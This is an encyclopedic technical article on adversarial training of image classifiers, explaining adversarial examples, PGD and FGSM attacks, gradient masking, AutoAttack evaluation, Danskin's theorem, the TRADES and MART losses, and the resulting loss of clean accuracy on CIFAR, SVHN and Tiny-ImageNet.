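# Adversarial Training with One Decision Boundary per Class

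## Classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning classifiers resistant to small input changes chosen to fool them. During training, an algorithm alters the examples to raise the model's error, and the model learns to give the altered examples their original labels. Researchers have developed the method mostly on image classifiers, and few other defences have held up as well under attack. However, the resulting models make more mistakes on ordinary images, and they need more data, parameters and computing time than models trained in the usual way.

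### From pixels to regions

An image classifier takes a picture and picks one class from a fixed list. Most research on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of the images used for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes. SVHN consists of house-number digits cropped from street photographs. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects and animals at 64 by 64 pixels.

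Each pixel of a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, or a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network turns those numbers into one score per class. Researchers call the scores logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

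$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes, the softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, which is always the class with the largest logit because the softmax keeps the scores in the same order.

Every possible input gets a prediction this way, including inputs that don't look like anything. The classifier therefore divides the input space into regions, one per class, though a region can consist of many separate pieces. A decision boundary lies wherever the predicted class changes, which is where the two largest logits are equal. Training shapes the boundary only indirectly, because the 50,000 training images occupy a minuscule fraction of the space and the network's formula supplies the predictions everywhere else.

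### Small changes that cross the boundary

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that these boundaries run surprisingly close to ordinary images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took an image $x$ and a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network assign $x + r$ to that class. They succeeded with every image on every network they studied, and the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Many also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

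Random noise of the same size reduces accuracy far less. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Most later researchers instead fix a limit on the size of the change and check whether any change within it causes one. They usually measure the size of a change $\delta$ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, and the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use, and the points within that distance of $x$ form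 a ball of radius ε (a cube for the ℓ∞ norm). If the model classifies $x$ correctly, an adversarial example exists exactly when some part of the ball lies across a decision boundary.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a value between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each stored value by up to 8. For example, if an orange pixel has red, green and blue values of 200, 120 and 3, the attacker can set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 11, since no value can go below 0. The pixel stays orange, but the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once and choose the direction for each separately.

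*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses this budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, along with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Both are small enough that the true label should stay the same. Each allows changes that the other forbids. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well over 0.5, while the ℓ2 budget lets an attacker move one value by 127/255 if the rest stay fixed.

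*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the $n$ input values, with weights of average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves each value by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the increase is about $96m$. If the directions are random instead, the changes mostly cancel and the typical shift is only a few times $m$. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same attack to work.

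The argument led them to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes very little compute. It calculates how the loss, a numerical measure of the model's error, changes with each input value (the gradient), then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of perturbed MNIST digits. When they trained the same type of network on a mixture of clean and perturbed digits, the error rate fell to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same magnitude left it between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from choosing the perturbations adversarially. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples, but their search for them was too slow to make this practical.

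The version of adversarial training that most researchers now treat as standard comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They described robust training as a contest in which an attacker picks the perturbation in the ball that raises the loss most, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Their attacker used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that raise the loss and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

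### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the problem of measurement

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Results have since improved a good deal. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models, and the most robust CIFAR-10 model at that budget reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy.

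Accuracy under a stated attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which is the share of images for which the model misclassifies no point in the ball. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer. If an attack finds an adversarial example, the model has failed on that image, but if it finds nothing, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak. Certification methods prove a lower bound, though Croce and colleagues note that this bound is often far below the true value.

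So a defence can score well by making attacks fail without moving the boundary away from the data. This typically happens through the gradient. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the image is

$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is extremely close to 1, every coefficient here is close to zero, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Rounding can turn it into exact zeros, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A model can reach that state without becoming any more robust. For example, multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by ten raises the top probability from 66.5% to 99.995%. Scaling all of a network's logits this way changes none of its predictions, so its decision boundaries stay where they were.

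Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a real case in a CIFAR-10 model from 2019. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss lowered that only to 79.67%. Other attacks brought it down to about 40%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work much better. (The model's creators had tested it more carefully and reported 43.17%, so here nobody was misled.)

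This problem is called gradient masking, where the model has no gradients useful to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven depended on it. Some used operations with no usable derivative. Others added randomness, or passed the image through such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Several defences cleaned up the image with a non-differentiable filter before classifying it, and the workaround for these was simple. Since the filter's output closely resembles its input, Athalye and colleagues ran the filter normally but computed the gradient as though it had left the image unchanged. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial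 training did not rely on masking, and its accuracy under attack stayed at 47%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. Something is wrong if a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, if an attacker who sees only the model's outputs (a black-box attacker) beats one with full access to its weights (a white-box attacker), or if an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero. These signs are useful, but passing the checklist proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask their gradients without showing the usual signs.

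### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each model. It runs them in sequence, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with long steps to explore the ball. When progress stalls, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
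- APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a loss that rescaling cannot flatten. In its basic form the loss is $-(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i)/(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3})$, where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, this is −0.5, and it remains −0.5 if one multiplies all three by ten. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one chosen wrong class at a time.
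- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, treating the boundary near the image as if it were flat.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, so the lack of a useful gradient does not stop it directly.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. One model had 89.48% accuracy against APGD-CE but 0% against APGD-DLR, which is a good reason to use more than one attack. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

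Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it can miss adversarial examples. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient carries almost no information. The defence's paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, with Square Attack causing most of the late drop. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign of gradient masking, ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and got 7.40%.

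That last step was a simple adaptive attack, meaning an attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence. A new defence needs this kind of test because it may unintentionally stop only the standard attacks. Adaptive testing is hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, although the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. Often those designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen. For each defence, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and its code, guessed at the weak point, built a loss aimed at it and revised the attack when it failed.

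In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Adversarial training is the main exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

### One boundary for clean and perturbed examples

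In nearly all forms of adversarial training, a perturbed picture of a cat keeps the label "cat", since it still shows a cat. An attack that pushes cats towards "dog" produces images on what would ordinarily be the dog side of the boundary, so the model has to bend the boundary outwards to include them. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, write that for each class, most methods seek "a common decision boundary encompassing both the clean and perturbed examples". They suspect that the perturbed examples follow a separate distribution and that forcing them into the original class is what lowers clean accuracy, so their method gives perturbed examples their own classes.

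## How projected gradient descent training produces a shared boundary

Ordinary training looks for the model parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training replaces the loss of each image with the highest loss that occurs anywhere in the ball around it. Mądry and colleagues write this goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

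Here $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images $x$ with labels $y$. The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

The label $y$ is the same for every $\delta$, so the model has to predict the original class at every point in the ball, and this requirement produces the shared boundary.

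If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69), the model gives the correct class a probability above 50% everywhere in the ball, so no allowed perturbation can make it misclassify the input. Computing this maximum exactly is impractical, so the training algorithm approximates it with PGD.

### One training step

The algorithm takes a small batch of training images and perturbs each one before updating the model. Mądry and colleagues used the numbers below for CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a perturbation budget of 8.

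1. Add random noise to the image $x$, which gives a random starting point $x^0$ inside the ball.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, using the original label, and move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than 8 away from where it was in $x$, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat the move and the correction until there have been seven moves. The result is the perturbed image $x'$.
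5. Calculate the gradient of the loss at $x'$ with respect to the model's weights, again using the original label. Average it over the batch and change the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

One move and its correction together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns a point to the ball if it has left. For an ℓ∞ budget the projection simply clips each value. If a value was 120 in the original image and has reached 127, a further step of 2 would take it to 129, and the projection puts it back at 128.

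The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel value separately. Moving one value by 2 doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so it makes sense to move all of them, even those that barely affect the loss. Under the ℓ2 norm, all the values share a single limit, so the attack usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if it is too long.

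The weights stay fixed during the attack. After the update, the algorithm discards $x'$, and the next time it reaches the same image, it attacks the current model from a new random start. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts per image at each step, since each image gets a new start on every pass through the data.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the special case of a single step. It normally starts at $x$ itself and uses the entire budget at once:

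$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This point is already in the ball, so at most it needs a correction to keep pixel values in their valid range. If the model's score were a weighted sum of the inputs, FGSM would find the worst perturbation exactly. In a neural network, the gradient changes along the way, so FGSM can miss the worst perturbation, while PGD recalculates the gradient after every short step. Training on FGSM examples sometimes produces models with no resistance to PGD.

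### How well PGD solves the inner problem

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, a point with a higher loss than its surroundings but not the highest in the ball. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they acknowledged that an isolated point with a far higher loss could still exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model, since AutoAttack later lowered its robust accuracy by only 3 points.

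Maximising the loss also doesn't always produce a wrong prediction. Suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 34%, 33% and 33% at one point in the ball, and the first class is correct. The prediction is right, but the cross-entropy is 1.08. At another point the probabilities are 45%, 55% and 0%, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first point over the second and misses the adversarial example.

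For this reason, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* proposes a different attack. For each wrong class $j$, the attack maximises the margin $z_j - z_y$, the amount by which that class's logit exceeds the correct class's logit. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. If the model misclassifies any point in the ball, an exact solution will find such a point. The weight update still uses cross-entropy with the original label, so the proposal strengthens the attack without changing the perturbed image's label.

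### Danskin's theorem

The objective is the maximum loss over the ball, but each weight update uses the gradient at one perturbed image, as if the worst perturbation would stay the same when the weights change. Danskin's theorem gives conditions under which this gradient is correct.

Write $g(\theta, \delta)$ for the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ and $\phi(\theta)$ for its maximum over all allowed $\delta$. Suppose that the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$ exists and is continuous, and that the set of allowed perturbations is closed and bounded. If exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ reaches the maximum, then

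$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The worst perturbation moves as the weights change, but for a very small change in the weights, that movement has a negligible effect on the loss. So the algorithm can treat $x'$ as an ordinary training image.

Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions. Most use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has a kink there, so the gradient isn't continuous. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that for this reason the theorem "does not strictly apply". Mądry and colleagues answer that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller part of the ball. The update therefore lowers the loss at that adversarial example, but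 this doesn't show what happens to the loss in the rest of the ball.

Ties are a more serious problem. When several perturbations share the highest loss, $\phi$ may have no gradient, and the theorem gives only its rate of change in a chosen direction $h$:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta^*} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

The maximum here runs over all the tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the algorithm can pick any one of them, and a small step against its gradient will lower $\phi$. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false. The original proof establishes that $\phi$ rises in the direction of the gradient. A smooth function would then have to fall in the opposite direction, but a function with a kink at that point can rise in both directions.

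Cevher, one of Latorre's co-authors, gives a counterexample. Let $g = \theta\delta$ with a single weight $\theta$ and $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that the maximum loss is $\phi(\theta) = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ gives the same loss. If the algorithm picks $\delta = 1$, the gradient is 1, and a step of any size $\eta$ moves the weight to $-\eta$ and raises the maximum loss from 0 to $\eta$.

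The same thing can happen when there is room to improve, unlike in this example, where zero is already the best value of $\theta$. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations, A and B, tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss is (1, 2) at A and (1, −2) at B. A small step of size $\eta$ against A's gradient lowers the loss at A by $5\eta$ but raises it at B by $3\eta$, so the maximum goes up. Lowering only the first weight by $\eta$ would have reduced both losses by $\eta$. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single adversarial example, since making the model less sensitive to one can make it more sensitive to another.

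Exact ties may be rare in real training, but near-ties are common. According to Cevher's slides, PGD runs from different starting points reach clearly separate perturbations with nearly equal losses, as Mądry and colleagues had also found. In a near-tie, the gradient at the worst perturbation is correct, but a step of ordinary size can still overshoot and raise the loss at the second-worst one.

Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial examples of the same image to look for a direction that lowers the maximum loss. On CIFAR-10, it was more stable than PGD training and improved robustness faster early on. But PGD training still worked better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using statistics from each batch. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain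 this, so the case for the standard update is mostly empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training, and the resulting models withstood attacks they had not trained on.

### What the update does to the boundary

An image counts as robustly correct only if its whole ball lies inside the region of its class. For every cat image in the training set to be robustly correct, the "cat" region must contain the whole ball of each one.

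Mądry and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a drawing of two groups of points that a straight line separates easily. When they draw an ℓ∞ ball (a square in two dimensions) around each point, some of the squares cross the line. A boundary can avoid all the squares, but it has to bend back and forth between them.

A linear classifier with two inputs is simple enough that we can work through one update by hand. Its weights are $w = (2, -1)$, its score is $w \cdot x$, and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. The score has no added constant (bias), so the boundary is a straight line through the origin. The training point is $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ with a positive label, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.3.

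The score at $x$ is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.8$, so the classifier is right. To lower the score, the attack reduces the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. The worst point in the ball is $x' = (0.2, 0.5)$, where the score is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, so the attack succeeds.

The drop of 0.9 is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, $0.3 \times (2 + 1)$. This formula holds for every linear model with an ℓ∞ budget. For other norms, the drop is the budget times the dual norm of the weights. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses this identity to write the robust loss without an inner maximisation. The identity also gives the distance from $x$ to the boundary, $0.8/3 \approx 0.27$. The ball has a radius of 0.3, so one corner of it crosses the boundary.

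PGD reaches the same corner. If it starts at (0.6, 0.1) and takes steps of 0.1, it arrives at (0.2, 0.5) after four steps. A fifth would take it to (0.1, 0.6), which is outside the ball, and the projection would bring it back.

Now the algorithm updates the weights. The logistic loss for a label $y$ of +1 or −1 is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})$, which is the cross-entropy for two classes. With a learning rate of 1, a step on the perturbed point with its original positive label gives

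$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,w \cdot x'}}\,x' = (2, -1) + 0.525 \times (0.2, 0.5) \approx (2.105, -0.738)$$

The score at $x'$ rises to about +0.05. Since $x'$ is still the worst point in the ball, the positive point is now robustly correct.

But suppose there is also a negative example at (0.4, 0.9). Before the update, its score was $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$, which was correct. Its score is now about +0.18, so the classifier gets this clean point wrong. The line had to turn to include the corner of the positive ball, and it passed over the negative point as it turned.

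The perturbation causes only part of this. An ordinary update on the clean point (0.5, 0.2) would also have raised the negative example's score, to about +0.02. But training on the perturbed point $x'$ raises it more than twice as much, partly because the loss is higher there and $x'$ lies closer to the negative example.

A real batch would usually contain negative examples too. The worst perturbation of (0.4, 0.9) is (0.7, 0.6), and adding the gradient at that point to the same update makes the weights about (1.62, −1.15). Both clean points are then on the correct side, but neither is robust. More training can't fix this, because no line through the origin keeps both balls on their correct sides.

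A horizontal boundary at 0.55 would avoid this failure. The positive ball covers second coordinates from −0.1 to 0.5 and the negative ball covers 0.6 to 1.2, so this boundary protects both points with 0.05 to spare on each side. A classifier with a bias can represent it, for example with the score $0.55 - x_2$, where $x_2$ is the second coordinate. Gradient descent with suitably decreasing steps would find some boundary that protects both points, because the robust logistic loss of a linear model is convex and so has no poor local minimum. In this example, a shared boundary reduces accuracy only because the model is too simple to represent one that protects both points.

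### Mixing clean and perturbed images

Researchers have proposed many other losses for adversarial training. Most change how much weight the clean and perturbed images get, or how the algorithm compares them. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still describes Mądry and colleagues' method and two of its variants, TRADES and MART, as solid benchmarks.

The simplest variant trains on both versions of each image:

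$$a\,L(\theta, x', y) + (1 - a)\,L(\theta, x, y)$$

The weight $a$ is between 0 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a mixture like this in 2014, whereas Mądry and colleagues used only the perturbed images. The difference is smaller than it looks because the clean image lies in its own ball. Its loss cannot exceed the inner maximum, so training on the worst point already limits the loss on the clean image. Adding a clean term gives ordinary mistakes more weight, but a perturbed image of a cat is still labeled as a cat.

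Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty for the distance between the model's outputs on $x$ and $x'$. The penalty directly pulls the two predictions together, which reinforces the shared region. A related method, clean logit pairing, keeps the penalty but applies the label only to the clean image.

### TRADES

TRADES is based on a decomposition of the robust error, the share of examples with at least one misclassified point in the ball. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) derives this decomposition for two classes, with labels $y$ of +1 and −1 and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction.

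An example can fail in two ways. The model may misclassify $x$ itself, which counts as a robust error because $x$ is in its own ball. Otherwise the model classifies $x$ correctly but misclassifies some other point $x'$ in the ball, so a decision boundary must run between them. No example can belong to both groups, and every robust error belongs to one of them. Therefore

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

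where the boundary error is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a boundary. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a clean error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% against 20-step PGD, so its boundary error under that attack was 41.5%. More than three quarters of its failures were images that it classified correctly until the attack changed them.

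Both errors are hard to minimise directly because they count mistakes, and a count has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace them with smooth upper bounds. The clean error becomes an ordinary loss on $x$ and $y$. The boundary error depends on whether $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have different signs, so its replacement compares the two predictions and doesn't use the label. They prove that the resulting bound is tight, meaning that no better one holds for every data distribution and classifier.

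For more than two classes, the usual form of the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k(x) \log\big(p_k(x)/p_k(x')\big)$, which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they diverge. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how much the boundary error counts. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training. If $\beta$ is very large, the loss favours a model that gives the same answer for every image, because such a model has no decision boundary and so no boundary error. Zhang and colleagues used weights of 1 and 6 in their main experiments. When they raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell.

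TRADES also changes the attack, using PGD to move away from the model's prediction on the clean image instead of the correct label, as in standard adversarial training. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x' = x$, so a search that started there would never leave. The algorithm therefore begins by adding very small random noise to the clean image.

This can make the two attacks perturb a picture in different directions. If the model classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog, the second term of TRADES trains it to call the perturbed picture a dog too, while the first term pulls the clean prediction back towards "cat". The second term penalises any change in the probabilities, even one that makes the model more confident in the right answer. It needs no labels, so researchers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

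The perturbed image still ends up in the original class, although the label influences it indirectly. The first term trains the model to place $x$ in the region of class $y$, and the second trains it to place the rest of the ball around $x$ in the same region.

### MART

Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART) deals with images that the model misclassifies even without a perturbation. An adversarial example normally starts from an image that the model classifies correctly, but standard adversarial training perturbs every image in the same way. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) tested whether this matters.

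They first trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training. It misclassified 13% of the clean training images, and they picked an equally large group from those it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, each time treating one group differently. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed drastically reduced final robustness, while doing the same to the correctly classified group had only a slight effect. Using FGSM instead of PGD on the misclassified images made almost no difference, so these images seem to need some perturbation but not a strong one. Adding a divergence term like the one in TRADES helped on both groups, but more on the misclassified images.

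The MART loss builds on these results:

$$-\log p_y(x') \;-\; \log\!\Big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\Big) \;+\; \beta\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

The perturbed image $x'$ comes from PGD on the cross-entropy with the original label, as in standard adversarial training. The first term is the standard loss. The second penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class, which widens the margin between it and the correct class. The third is the divergence from TRADES, multiplied by the probability that the model gives to wrong classes on the clean image. This multiplier is 0.1 if the model gives the correct class 90% on the clean image, and 0.8 if it gives 20%. A smooth multiplier avoids a hard split between correctly and incorrectly classified images, which would have no useful gradient.

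On a misclassified image, the terms partly conflict because the divergence keeps the perturbed prediction close to the clean prediction, which is wrong. Wang and colleagues reason that classifying the perturbed version correctly may be too hard, since the model fails even without a perturbation, and that keeping the output stable is more achievable. MART changes how strongly different images influence the boundary, but it doesn't give perturbed images a region of their own, because the first two terms still use the original label.

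### The two-point example under each loss

Each of these losses can approach zero only if the model assigns class $y$ with near certainty to both $x$ and $x'$. If the attack has found the worst point, the whole ball must lie in the region of class $y$.

The linear classifier from before shows the common effect. It again starts with weights of (2, −1) and takes one step on the positive point with a learning rate of 1. The worst perturbation is (0.2, 0.5) under all four losses. The mixed loss weights clean and perturbed points equally, and $\beta$ is 6 for both TRADES and MART.

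| Loss | What the attack maximises | Score at the perturbed positive point (before: −0.10) | Score at the clean negative point (before: −0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Cross-entropy with the original label | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| Standard | Cross-entropy with the original label | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| TRADES | Divergence from the clean prediction | +0.11 | +0.26 |
| MART | Cross-entropy with the original label | +0.27 | +0.58 |

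Every loss moves the perturbed point into the positive region, but also pushes the clean negative point across the boundary. The sizes of these steps can't be used to rank the methods, because they depend on the chosen weights and learning rate. MART's step is large here mainly because its second term equals its first when there are only two classes, which doubles the perturbed point's effect on the step.

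## How much clean accuracy is lost

With every loss in the two-point example, correcting a perturbed point meant misclassifying a clean one. On real images, the same effect appears as lower clean accuracy. Levi and Kontorovich compared ordinary training with standard adversarial training on three datasets, using an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They used WRN-34-10 (34 layers, ten times the usual width, about 46 million parameters) for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and PreAct ResNet-18 (18 layers, about 11 million parameters) for SVHN.

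| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss (percentage points) | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.43% | 85.10% | 10.33 | 51.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.30% | 56.73% | 22.57 | 24.12% |
| SVHN | 96.85% | 89.90% | 6.95 | 45.25% |

AutoAttack brings the accuracy of the ordinary models down to zero on all three datasets, so adversarial training gains more robust accuracy than it loses in clean accuracy. But whether this is a good bargain depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that attackers perturb a share $q$ of the images and that every mistake costs the same. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary model gets 95.43% × (1 − q) of the images right, while the adversarially trained model gets 85.10% × (1 − q) + 51.52% × q. The second is better only if q is above 17%. The threshold is 13% on SVHN and 48% on CIFAR-100.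 (A mistake that an attacker chose may well cost more than an accidental one, which would lower these thresholds.)

The loss on CIFAR-10 is almost the same for a smaller network. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 models that reached 94.52% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 84.16% with standard adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 the loss was 19.2 points, from 74.15% to 54.94%. On SVHN it was 3.5 points, half of what Levi and Kontorovich found, but the model was less robust, with 41.76% accuracy against AutoAttack.

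Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 with all three main methods and added the Tiny-ImageNet dataset. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs at 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% | 46.32% / 17.07% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 55.39% / 24.51% | 46.75% / 16.60% |
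| MART | 77.93% / 46.70% | 49.83% / 25.00% | 39.70% / 17.18% |

MART has 5 to 7 points less clean accuracy than standard training and practically the same AutoAttack accuracy. It is 1 to 2 points more robust against ten steps of PGD, so testing with only that weaker attack would have made the loss of clean accuracy look worthwhile.

Small differences in accuracy between papers don't mean much. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report 83.80% clean and 47.68% AutoAttack accuracy for standard adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*. Across the three groups, clean accuracy varies by 1.2 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.9, although the method, network and budget are the same. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack accuracy ranges from 21.04% to 25.02%. Details such as the learning rate and when to stop training probably explain most of this variation.

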